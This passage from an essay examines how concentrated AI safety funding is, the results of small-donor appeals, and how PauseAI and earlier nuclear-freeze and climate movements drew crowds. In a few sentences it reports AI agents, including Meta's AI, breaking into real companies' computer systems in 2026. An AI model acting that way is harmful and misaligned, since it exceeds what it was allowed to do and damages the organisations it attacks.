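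Coefficient's money still comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its $400 million covers only the grants it has published, so the true figure may be higher. Longview mostly advises other rich people on their giving. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Taylor (2026) explained in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that a restructuring of the company had given the foundation access to significant resources. The foundation's AI programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so not all of the $250 million would go to AI safety in the usual sense.

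The total counts some money twice, because Coefficient gives to BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund is putting about $2 million into Lightcone Commons.

Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund accept gifts from ordinary donors, but both are very small. In 2025, Manifund made 234 grants averaging about $26,000, while Coefficient published 226 averaging about $1.8 million. The field would need four million donors giving $100 a year to replace Coefficient's 2025 grants.

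### Between two and three equal funders

Economists who study monopoly use a measure of concentration that also works for donors. It gives the "effective number" of equal funders, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the money. This number is ten if ten funders give equal amounts and one if a single funder gives everything.

Coefficient had 72.2% of the table's total in 2025, and squaring 0.722 gives 0.521. Longview's squared share adds 0.012 and the other funders' squared shares add 0.008, for a sum of 0.541. Dividing 1 by 0.541 gives an effective number of 1.8 funders. The same calculation gives 2.7 for 2026, because Coefficient's share falls to 56% even though its spending more than doubles.

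By this measure, MIRI had a broader donor base in 2013 than the whole field had in 2025. Its effective number of donors would have been about seven if everyone except McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn had given very small amounts. The true number was somewhat lower because some of the others gave thousands of dollars.

The improvement in 2026 is less secure than it looks.

| Change to the 2026 figures | Effective number of funders |
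|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Longview directs no more money after June | 2.4 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 2.1 |
| Longview's money comes from many equally small donors | 3.0 |

Most of the rise in funding since 2025 depends on the OpenAI Foundation. If the field wants to rely less on Moskovitz, the alternative money would come largely from OpenAI's nonprofit arm. That would be an odd way to diversify, because the field studies OpenAI's products.

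The index also leaves out a good deal of money, including funding from universities, government agencies, AI companies' own safety teams and the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute once received a gift of cryptocurrency that *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* values at $600 million, though it could turn perhaps half of that into cash. The British government's AI Security Institute has assembled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The first funding round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

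If three of the companies had each spent $200 million on safety research in 2025, including them would raise the effective number for that year from 1.8 to 4.7. But an independent group can't apply for the money a company spends on its own researchers' salaries, so the lower figure is a better guide to its choices.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that too much of the field's funding comes from it. It says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. It advises more than 20 individual donors and invites others who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch.

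The newest attempt to bring in more funders also starts with wealthy people. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform where anyone who gives away $100,000 or more a year can examine applications and share the cost of grants. When two rich donors like the same project, each would rather the other paid for it, and the platform's rules address this problem. If funders with budgets of $9 million and $1 million both want a project to have $100,000, they pay $90,000 and $10,000, in proportion to their budgets. If the smaller funder thinks the project deserves $150,000, that funder pays the last $50,000 alone.

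Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Together they account for roughly three fifths of the money on the provisional list of funders.

### What happened when they asked

MIRI kept appealing to individuals after large grants reached the field. Its summer 2015 drive raised $631,957 from 263 people (MIRI, *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!*, 2015). The table lists that drive with three later appeals.

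| Appeal | Target | Raised from donors, before matching | Donors | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, summer 2015 | – | $631,957 | 263 | $2,400 |
| MIRI, autumn 2016 | $750,000 | $589,316 | 247 | $2,390 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $6 million | $1,802,437 | about 350 | $5,150 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, from December 2025 | $2 million | $1,458,355 | 69 | $21,100 |

MIRI's 2016 appeal is a small test of whether large grants crowd out other donations. *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) reported both a shortfall of about $160,000 and a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. The grant gave other donors a good excuse not to give, but donors had closed the gap by 22 December. MIRI had guessed that many were waiting for the end of the year, when Americans do much of their giving, and it seems to have been right.

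MIRI then ran no fundraisers between 2019 and December 2025. In the 2025 fundraiser, 195 of its roughly 350 donors were new, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Individuals gave nearly three times as much as in 2015, although the field's largest funder had grown enormously since then. If that funder's money had strongly discouraged other donors, MIRI should have found fewer of them. But AI had also become far more prominent in those ten years, and MIRI's leaders had just published a bestselling book about its dangers, so the appeal might still have raised more without the billionaires' money in the field.

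Even with $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, MIRI reached only 57% of its $6 million target. It expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times what the 350 donors had given together. MIRI now has enough money for the next few years, so it has much less need to ask anyone else. A large grant can therefore shrink an organisation's donor base even if no donor decides to free-ride.

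Lightcone Infrastructure turned to individual donors after several foundations stopped or reduced their grants, for what Lightcone describes as political or institutional reasons. It runs LessWrong, the online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, and Lighthaven, a conference site in Berkeley. In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone said it needed about $2 million, hoped for $3 million and would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its donation page shows just over $1.4 million, though some supporters may have given by other routes.

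Lightcone could offer donors things that an asteroid telescope cannot. Donors who give more than $1,000 get a T-shirt, and those who give more than $2,000 get a plaque at Lighthaven. For more than $20,000, they can have a meeting room or gazebo there named after them, which they can visit and use. Many donors also used the LessWrong forum and felt they owed it something. One who gave $3,000 had tried to choose an amount that would keep the site going if every user followed the same policy. This reasoning counters free-riding, but it works best among people who already think of themselves as a group.

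The supporters MIRI calls small donors gave $5,150 on average, which is not a small donation in the ordinary sense, and Lightcone's 69 donors fit the term even less. We can therefore learn little from either appeal about people with $20 to spare. Lightcone's appeal was almost 15,000 words long and written for readers who knew the organisation well. Yet Lightcone had just built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, which has had more than 9 million views. If one view in 10,000 had led to a gift of $100, Lightcone would have gained 900 donors and $90,000. That would have covered about two weeks of its needs and given it 14 times as many donors.

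### Whether a small gift still matters

When billionaires first gave large sums to effective altruism, small charities connected with the movement complained that donors turned them away, assuming that every good project already had enough money. Economists call this crowding out, and here it occurred among people who followed the field closely enough to know who funded it. Some donors also felt less respected. In the movement's early days, people who gave away a tenth of their salary could expect admiration, but later they were more likely to hear that they should change careers. If respect is part of what donors get in return for giving, a rich funder can reduce that reward even without funding the projects those donors would have supported.

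People who think small gifts still matter reply that the size of the total is irrelevant. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to a research group that Coefficient also supports. Either the group has $1,000 more to spend, or Coefficient gives it $1,000 less and spends that money elsewhere. In both cases the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 Coefficient gave away. A donor who trusts the foundation's judgement can therefore do as much good per dollar as the foundation does, without employing any researchers.

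Both halves of this argument can fail. A group that has hired everyone it can usefully manage may do almost nothing with another $1,000, and a foundation that saves $1,000 may leave it in the bank. The second objection was strong around 2021, when critics pointed out that Open Philanthropy was giving away less than 2% of its endowment a year. It is weaker now that Coefficient may spend $1 billion on AI safety in a year, because money it saves on one grant is more likely to go to another soon.

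A small gift might even do more good than a foundation's. If a group refuses to take more than half its income from Coefficient, every dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from the foundation. Coefficient calls this an implicit match. Donors shouldn't count on it, though, because a gift brings in no extra money if the foundation would have filled the funding gap anyway. Karnofsky has said that Open Philanthropy sometimes supplied 95% of an organisation's budget, and that the real multiplier was less than one to one.

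Timing may matter more. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, argues that the established organisations that receive large grants exist only because somebody gave them a small amount first. A person can give a friend $5,000 to try out a research project, which is hard for a foundation with a billion dollars to distribute because its staff don't know the friend. But few people outside the field know promising researchers they could fund this way.

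A small donor who doesn't know where to give could join a donor lottery. A thousand people each put in $100, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the $100,000 goes. Each has the same expected influence as if they had given the $100 directly, but the winner has a good reason to spend weeks on the choice. The reasoning is hard to fault, but the lottery seems hopeless as a way to attract the public, because 999 of the donors never get to choose.

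All these arguments consider only the amount of money donated, and by that measure ordinary donors are bound to look marginal. Everything that Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave in 2025, plus the latest MIRI and Lightcone appeals, comes to about $12 million. Even if individuals had supplied all of it, that would equal only 2% of what the funders in the table gave in 2025.

For some organisations, the number of donors matters more than the amount they give. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund has over 2,000 individual donors, and Longview says their support can help a group show that it is independent of major funders and the AI industry. The number of donors also matters in American elections, because candidates may accept only a few thousand dollars from each person, so even those with rich supporters need many contributors. A think tank that tells legislators to regulate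 AI companies could gain credibility as an independent group from 10,000 people giving $20 each, but not from another $10 million from Moskovitz.

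## When abstract dangers did draw crowds

Abstract dangers can move the public. In November 2026 about 1,000 people joined a march through London, organised by PauseAI UK, to demand a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. Two people had come to the group's first protest three years earlier. The older movements against nuclear weapons and climate change also drew crowds over harm that had not yet happened, or had not happened to most of those who joined.

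### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Most arms-control proposals dealt with warhead limits and missile ranges, which few voters could follow. Supporters could explain a freeze in one sentence, and because it would bind both countries, they could answer critics who accused them of wanting the United States to disarm alone.

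Local referendums on the nuclear freeze gave volunteers work to do. The results could not bind the president or the Soviet Union, but a volunteer could help win a vote in a few weekends. In November 1980 organisers put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, and it won in 59 of 62 towns, including most of those that Ronald Reagan carried the same day. About 160 Vermont town meetings backed it in March 1982, and that November it won in eight of the nine states that voted on it. More than ten million Americans voted for a freeze in 1982, about 60% of those who voted on the question.

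Churches supplied halls, newsletters and people who already met every week, and doctors added authority. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott had helped to revive, held public meetings where doctors described what a single nuclear bomb would do to the audience's own city, including which hospitals it would destroy. These descriptions made a future catastrophe feel close, even though there were no photographs of its victims to show. However, the doctors could draw on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and asteroid campaigners have nothing comparable.

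Disarmament groups raised many small gifts by mailing appeals to likely supporters and knocking on doors. Foundations and rich donors also paid for some of the work. Harold Willens, a wealthy businessman, chaired the campaign for the California referendum.

Remarks by officials in Reagan's administration helped draw people to the antinuclear movement. Some talked as if the country could fight a nuclear war and survive it, and one, T. K. Jones, told a reporter that people could live through an attack by digging a hole, covering it with doors and shovelling earth on top. On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, a crowd estimated at between half a million and a million people filled Central Park in New York and the streets around it.

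The freeze campaign declined quickly. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution, and later that month it voted money for a new nuclear missile, the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. Reagan began saying he wanted a world without nuclear weapons, and in 1984 he won 49 states against an opponent who supported the freeze. By 1987 the campaign had merged with SANE, an older disarmament group.

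The number of nuclear warheads in the world kept rising until about 1986, so the danger remained after the crowds had left. The sociologist David Meyer, who wrote a history of the campaign, argues that Congress and the arms-control establishment took up the issue in a milder form, which left the movement with less to demand. Reagan's change of tone probably also made war seem less likely. Under either explanation, people became less alarmed, much like the donors who stopped giving to the World Health Organization's Covid fund while deaths were still rising.

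### The school strikes

In August 2018, after a summer of heat and forest fires, 15-year-old Greta Thunberg refused to go to school and sat alone outside the Swedish parliament. Organisers of the school strikes that followed counted about four million people at protests around the world on 20 September 2019, and 7.6 million over that week.

Organisers tend to overestimate crowds. In Berlin they counted 270,000 people, while the police counted about 100,000. Even if every count that day was inflated in the same proportion, about one and a half million people took part.

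School strikes suited pupils, who already gather in one place every weekday and know one another. McAdam's study of the students who went to Mississippi suggests that having friends who are going matters a lot. Pupils also lost little by missing a few lessons, and their absence annoyed adults, which got the strikes into the news. Their demand was much vaguer than the freeze campaign's, since Thunberg asked governments to listen to the scientists without specifying policies.

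Covid ended mass gatherings six months later, and the strikes have never returned to their former size. But climate campaigning could still rely on older organisations, several of which are funded largely by small gifts. Greenpeace, for example, takes no money from governments or companies. It found many of its supporters through campaigns about whales and nuclear tests, before most people had heard of global warming, so their gifts are only partly evidence that the public will pay to prevent a future disaster. The same doubt applies to the Planetary Society, whose members may have joined for the pictures of Saturn.

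Climate change has also raised only modest sums, and it evidently did not attract donors to the same degree as protesters. ClimateWorks, a foundation that tracks climate philanthropy, has for years estimated that climate causes receive less than 2% of worldwide giving, including money from large foundations. In the United States, all environmental and animal causes together received about 4% of charitable giving in 2025, and some of that went to zoos and animal shelters.

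### PauseAI before the surge

The Dutch campaigner Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in May 2023 with an online chat server. Only a handful of people came to its first protest that month, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds by da Rui and Fournes, two of the group's leaders. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that Alistair Stewart organised the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and that Joseph Miller, who now runs the UK branch, attended.

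Warnings about AI came with simple demands and famous messengers in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and it collected more than 30,000 signatures. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google and warned that the technology might escape human control. Thousands of people were willing to sign a letter about AI in the same year that two people stood outside DeepMind.

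PauseAI grew slowly. In about September 2025 it had over 600 members, chapters in 13 countries and more than 700 signatures on its statement. It described a recent grant from the Future of Life Institute as a significant boost, and was hiring for four paid posts, including leaders for its British and French chapters. The Institute had itself grown through gifts from very rich people, including Elon Musk. So the best-known popular movement on AI risk owed part of its growth to a patron, as 1Day Sooner did when it recruited volunteers willing to be infected.

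It was a small part of PauseAI's small budget. Da Rui and Fournes write that by mid-2026 the organisation had operated for three years on less than $600,000 in total, excluding PauseAI US, a separate body. Coefficient Giving's published grants for AI safety in 2025 alone came to more than 600 times as much. By mid-2026, PauseAI had groups in over 15 countries, and around 200 people a month applied to volunteer, more than it could take in. Its French chapter had more than 100 paying members and could put staff on its own payroll.

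Much of its work made things easier for beginners. Members got a tool for emailing a politician in under a minute, and experienced volunteers travelled to new cities to help with leaflets and a first meeting. An Australian organiser who commented on the appeal by da Rui and Fournes once spent about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, the politician's staff said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The organiser's chapter now shares sample emails and sends an experienced member along to a newcomer's first meeting. These measures fit resource mobilisation theory, since none of them requires anyone to become more worried.

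In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest until then. About half of the marchers came with Pull The Plug, a new group concerned with the harm AI does now. But when a Czech branch held its first demonstration in Prague, Sedlák's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon* described public interest as small so far.

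### A resignation in September

During the summer of 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of real companies several times, and existing campaigners took this up at once. WeMove Europe, which runs online campaigns on many subjects, opened its petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) with the news that Meta's AI had hacked a company, the third such case in a few weeks. The petition asked the European Union to work towards a temporary pause.

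Then, in early September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. Coxon warned that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as worded in a headline in *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (Overton, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Security experts were less alarmed, telling Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction*, that the break-ins already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

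Researchers had resigned with warnings before and drawn much less attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to a more receptive public rather than to the resignation itself. People had warned about AI risk for years, but their warnings had not spread beyond those who already cared. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and AI's new results in mathematics had since persuaded outsiders that the subject might concern them. Lambert also thinks that fear is the simplest story to spread. He made this judgement in the middle of the week in question, and we can't test what would have happened that September without the break-ins, but it does explain why Hinton, who was much more famous, had not drawn crowds in 2023.

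PauseAI UK held an emergency protest at the gates of Downing Street within days of the resignation. One of its organisers was Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put a degree on hold to work on AI safety. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiled Rehman in October. Rehman had already handed out leaflets and run media campaigns for the group. A movement that had to find organisers after the resignation would have responded much more slowly.

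### Counting supporters

Foot wrote on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the British campaign in recent days, but gave no source for this number and did not explain what signing up involved. If it meant leaving an email address, it was closer to signing the 2023 letter than to joining a union. The other counts of support for AI campaigns measure different things.

| When | What was counted | Number | Where the number comes from |
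|---|---|---|---|
| About September 2025 | Members of PauseAI worldwide | over 600 | PauseAI |
| February 2026 | Marchers in London | about 300 | The organisers |
| Mid-2026 | Applications to volunteer with PauseAI | about 200 a month | PauseAI |
| Mid-2026 | Paying members of PauseAI France | over 100 | PauseAI |
| September 2026 | Sign-ups to PauseAI UK | tens of thousands | A local newspaper, without a source |
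| 20 October 2026 | Protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco | about two dozen | A reporter |
| 21 November 2026 | Marchers in London | about 1,000 | News reports, without a source |
| 5 December 2026 | Marchers in London, mostly against present harms | hundreds | A news report |

The November march went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, reports that most of the marchers were young and wanted an international treaty. One of them compared the treaty to the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the same figure of about 1,000 marchers and reports that PauseAI called the rally its largest. The two reports may well have taken this round number from the same source, and the actual crowd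 could easily have been 700 or 1,300.

Even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000, at most one in 20 of those who signed up in September marched in November. Many who signed up must live far from London.

By one estimate, the march was not far above the earlier trend either. Before the surge, PauseAI UK estimated that its protests doubled in size roughly every seven months. At that rate, the 300 people who protested in February would have become a little over 700 by late November, which would mean that the most dramatic month in the movement's history added about 300 marchers. This probably understates the month's effect, because only about half of the February crowd had come with PauseAI, and 150 people doubling at the same rate would have become about 360. The trend itself rests on a few small protests, and critics have pointed out that the early ones hardly grew at all.

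The only donors in the table are the French chapter's paying members. How much money the September sign-ups might bring in depends heavily on how many of them would give. The UK branch's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year before the surge. About 830 people, or 4% of the 20,000 who signed up, could cover that by giving £10 a month each. In M+R's study of American nonprofits, however, only 0.34% of people who had just taken another action online went on to donate. At that rate, the 20,000 would produce 68 donors and, at the same £10 a month, about £8,000 a year. Frightened people may be more generous than the average petition signer, and the branch could ask them more than once, but covering its costs would require about twelve times the donation rate in M+R's study.

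Organisers did not think the surge had solved their money problems. On 25 November Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, wrote that grassroots groups had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, and that extra money would be useful within weeks rather than months. Gates founded one such group and most of the others described themselves for the article, so they had an incentive to exaggerate their need, but PauseAI's accounts make the claim believable. PauseAI had estimated that it needed at least $300,000 a year to keep its international team running, and it expected to run out of money in October. Large funders had mostly avoided protest groups, and small donors were not yet giving enough to make up for it.

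### What the polls add

Far more people worry about AI than have joined any effort to address it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast and want companies to develop it more carefully. In Wiblin's view, however, the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

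The Australian organiser whom a politician's office had turned away mentioned surveys in which four fifths of people were concerned about AI's negative effects and a fifth saw a risk of extinction within 20 years. If British opinion is similar, about 11 million of Britain's 55 million or so adults see a risk of extinction, roughly 11,000 for each person who marched in November.

That ratio is less damning than it sounds, because a poll question takes ten seconds to answer and gives people no way to say they have never thought about the matter. Someone can agree that "AI is moving too fast" and still care more about rent, hospitals and football. The freeze campaign had a better measure, because a referendum at least required people to go and vote, though most of those voters were at the polling station for other reasons.

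The polls make it hard to argue that AI campaigns stayed small because the public thought the danger was imaginary. Millions of people agreed with the organisers, at least mildly, but very few of them had been telephoned.

### Jobs, water and data centres

Some of the protesters in autumn 2026 were worried about something other than extinction. On 20 October, people walked out in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes the San Francisco rally, where one placard read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". If all 50 rallies had been as small as that one, the walkout would have involved about 1,200 people, though others may have been larger.

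The nonprofit behind the walkout, Irreplaceable, had existed only since August. It could organise in 50 places so soon because its founders were climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, who already had members to call on. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate organisation 350.org, has led another new American group, Humans in Control, since August. In London, people signing up through Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* could join a climate, student, trade union, anti-racist or LGBTQ+ bloc. Pull The Plug organised that march, on 5 December, with the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

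Alliances of this kind had begun before the surge. Teachers' and actors' unions, a congress of Christian leaders and PauseAI all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. PauseAI has also looked for local grievances on its own. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" used fears about employment to start conversations about catastrophe, and its French chapter held demonstrations in three cities and collected over 70 personal testimonies.

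Some of this mobilisation may therefore not be against an abstract risk. Another Australian organiser, a maths teacher who helped to found the national chapter, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. Opposing a data centre, a large building that uses local water and electricity, is much like opposing a motorway. If half of the November marchers came mainly for such reasons, about 500 people marched to prevent human extinction.

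PauseAI's leaders answer that people change their minds once they arrive. According to da Rui and Fournes, those who came to an assembly after the February march because of present harms ended up supporting the pause of their own accord. Newcomers could also change the movement, and the same leaders list a drift into general hostility to technology among the ways it might fail, though they have an interest in believing that they can prevent this.

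Either way, the mixed crowd is more like the older movements than a crowd drawn by a single concern would be. Few of the churchgoers who voted for the nuclear freeze, for example, had joined their church because of arms control.

### What the three movements shared

Accounts of why these campaigns drew crowds repeatedly mention an event that made the danger visible, an identifiable messenger, a simple demand, existing networks, and a grievance close to home.

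| | Nuclear freeze | School strikes | AI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | An arms build-up and officials' talk of surviving a nuclear war | The heat and fires of 2018 | AI agents breaking into companies |
| Named messenger | Helen Caldicott and other doctors | Greta Thunberg | Jacob Coxon |
| Simple demand | Yes: both sides stop | No: listen to the scientists | Yes: do not build the next generation |
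| Existing networks | Churches, doctors, town meetings | Schools, environmental groups | Unions and climate groups, and PauseAI's own chapters |
| Local grievance | Weak in most places | Fires, floods and heatwaves | Jobs and data centres |

A simple demand seems to help, but the school strikes grew larger than the freeze without one. Miller told Foot that PauseAI asks for something easier than climate campaigners do, because nobody has to use less energy. PauseAI does ask for less sacrifice, but it made the same request in 2023 and hardly anyone came.

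Abstract dangers could also draw crowds without a local grievance. Most Americans who voted for the freeze had no missile base nearby, although the doctors' talks did much to make a distant war feel local.

Once a story is large enough, reporters will find a person to represent it, so any list of successful movements will contain famous people. Their presence is therefore weak evidence that the messenger matters. Coxon had been unknown, and Lambert's account suggests that almost any insider who resigned that month might have had a similar effect.

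The two remaining factors, the trigger and the networks, were present in all three cases. PauseAI's failure in 2023 can be compared with its later success. In 2023 it had the demand and, in Hinton, a better messenger than most campaigns could hope for, but it had no chapters and no AI had broken into anything. By September 2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries, and AI break-ins had occurred. Because both factors had changed, the comparison cannot show which mattered more. AI had also become far more capable, and many more people used it every day.

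### Victims, distance, return and role

The explanation based on missing victims fits the three movements worst, because none of them depended on a picture of one suffering person. Thunberg was a messenger rather than a victim, and the technology companies that AI agents broke into were unlikely to inspire pity.

Free-riding doesn't explain well why people give no time. Each marcher's effect on a treaty between nuclear powers is close to nothing, yet at least half a million people marched in New York. Marchers get a day out with friends for a cause they can be proud of, a reward that donors to a space telescope don't get. Free-riding is a more plausible explanation for why people give little money. The climate movement brought millions of people into the streets and still receives a very small share of the world's donations, and PauseAI had a few hundred members before even its strongest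 chapter had a hundred paying ones.

These cases fit fairly well with the idea that abstract dangers draw few people because they feel distant. Each surge began when something made the danger feel nearer, whether an official recommending shovels or a researcher giving a date. The freeze movement also lost its crowds once Reagan sounded calmer, although the arsenals were still growing. But a forecast isn't always enough. Some researchers had given short and frightening timelines for years before Coxon did, with little response outside their own circles.

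These cases partly support the idea that these fields attracted few people because they gave the public nothing to do. When organisers offered a ballot to campaign for, a class to walk out of or an email to send, many people accepted. But when PauseAI offered a role in 2023, its first volunteer in London had only one companion. A defender of the idea could fairly reply that two people with no budget have not really asked the public for anything, but the same is true of most of the organisations that never tried to involve it.

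This comparison covers only three movements, all chosen because they drew crowds. With five features and three cases, nearly any combination of features could appear to explain their success. A proper test would include campaigns that had the same advantages and failed. Pandemic preparedness in 2021 is one example. It had the most visible trigger of all, well-known scientists to speak for it and a public that told pollsters it wanted prevention, but no mass movement appeared. That might be because it lacked an organisation with members, and also because it had nobody to blame, a problem it shares with asteroid defence. If having nobody to blame was a reason, the methods of these three movements may not work in either field.

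The AI case is also only three months old. Humans in Control, which asks for small monthly gifts and trains volunteers to lead teams, says it is too early to tell whether its volunteers will stay and take on responsibility without staff to direct them. The freeze campaign brought hundreds of times as many people onto the street in June 1982 as PauseAI has so far, but it faded within three years.

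## Whether large funders set a field's priorities

Large funders have given far more to AI safety research than to protest groups such as PauseAI. They may have steered the field towards research and away from protest, or the field's founders may have preferred research all along and found funders who agreed.

Funders can steer a field without giving orders. Suppose five research groups and five protest groups apply to a foundation, which funds four of the research groups and one of the protest groups. Once the unfunded groups have closed, the field looks as though it always preferred research, even though nobody has changed their mind. Funders can also reward a tactic such as policy work, so that a group that marched last year opens a policy office this year. Some groups change course without being asked because they guess what a funder wants. One adviser to wealthy donors recalls strategy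 meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Funders who pay to train newcomers also help decide which questions those newcomers learn to ask.

### Protest first, money later

In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper reports of Black American protest with records of outside funding to find out whether the money had started the civil rights movement and whether it had made it more moderate. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, summarises their results. The protests came before the grants. Most of the money went to moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and Jenkins and Eckert concluded that it channelled them in a more moderate direction. But foundations also funded some well-known militants, apparently to help rather than restrain them, and the grants did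 not seem to distract the movement from the more radical Black Power agenda. Funding fell after 1973, when there was less disruption.

Herbert Haines found in 1984 that donations to moderate groups grew between the 1950s and 1970 as other activists became more militant. He inferred that the militants made donors more eager to support the moderates. If so, the militants influenced what funders chose to support. Similarly, marches outside AI company offices might bring in more money for think tanks than for the marchers.

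### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The strongest evidence that a funder changed a movement's aims concerns the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading American civil rights organisation of the early twentieth century. Its main cause was ending lynching, but it later became famous for its lawsuits against segregated schools. *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) attributes the change to the Garland Fund, a foundation financed by the heir Charles Garland. Francis calls this "movement capture".

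Francis read the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often the board discussed racial violence, labour, education and voting. Racial violence came up most often in every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply. At first, the Fund paid for what the NAACP wanted, including newspaper advertisements for a federal law against lynching. But in May 1929 its directors stopped accepting applications and decided to support only projects that they or their committees had sponsored.

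James Weldon Johnson led the NAACP and sat on the Fund's board. In 1924 he gave the board five recommendations, with the campaign against lynching first and fairer school funding last. The Fund's 1929 plan would have spent about $300,000 on civil rights, but only $10,000 on fighting lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The next version of the plan left lynching out. While the Fund's treasurer was pressing for revisions, Walter White of the NAACP asked him to say exactly what he had in mind and promised, "I will give you what you want." The board approved $100,000 for lawsuits by six votes to five.

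The NAACP was in no position to refuse the Garland Fund. Before then, no foundation had supported it and nobody had given it as much as $1,000, because rich donors thought it too radical.

*Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022) argues that the NAACP's leaders had their own reasons for turning to schools. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, had asked the Garland Fund to pay for a study of unequal schooling. Johnson had told the Fund that better schools would help Black workers join the labour movement, which was what most of the Fund's directors cared about. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst, 2020) summarises Witt's view that NAACP leaders subtly turned the Fund's money towards their existing agenda.

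White's letter is strong evidence of a funder's influence, since he was asking the funder what to put in his own organisation's plan. But the stock market crash then cut the grant to barely $30,000, and the NAACP kept up the school lawsuits for another two decades, until the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. That it continued after the money ran out suggests it had not taken up schools only for the money.

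Yet a small grant can set an organisation's direction for a long time. The lawyer who ran the campaign from 1934 concentrated on education because his reduced budget would not cover two issues, and each school case then prepared the way for the next. Francis expects funders to have the most influence over organisations that are young or short of other donors. The AI protest groups of 2026 fit that description much better than an established research institute with several patrons does.

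### Paying for a new kind of organisation

Foundations can also create the groups they want. In the 1980s environmentalists called for boycotts of tropical timber, but by the late 1990s many were promoting a label for wood from well-managed forests. The sociologist Tim Bartley argued in 2007 that foundations did much to cause this shift by funding the labelling system and drawing both radical and moderate groups into it. The MacArthur Foundation's *Forest Stewardship Council* lists a grant of $100,000 in 1992 "to establish an international organization" to monitor such labels, and at least $800,000 more by 1999. The protesters still mattered, because shops had little reason to stock labelled wood until campaigners picketed them.

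Coefficient Giving has helped build AI safety in a similar way. It has supported courses that trained more than 4,500 people and tests that government institutes use to check new AI models for dangerous abilities. It also funds MATS, a research training programme. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in the field. That percentage is weak evidence of influence, because people who apply for such a programme already want to work on AI safety.

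Better evidence that training can change what people do comes from American law. From 1976 an institute funded by companies and conservative foundations taught short economics courses to federal judges, and about 40% of them had attended by 1990. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu found that judges who had attended used more economic language in their opinions and ruled against regulators more often. If a course of a few weeks can do that to experienced judges, a fellowship could well influence a student who has not yet chosen a research topic.

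### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

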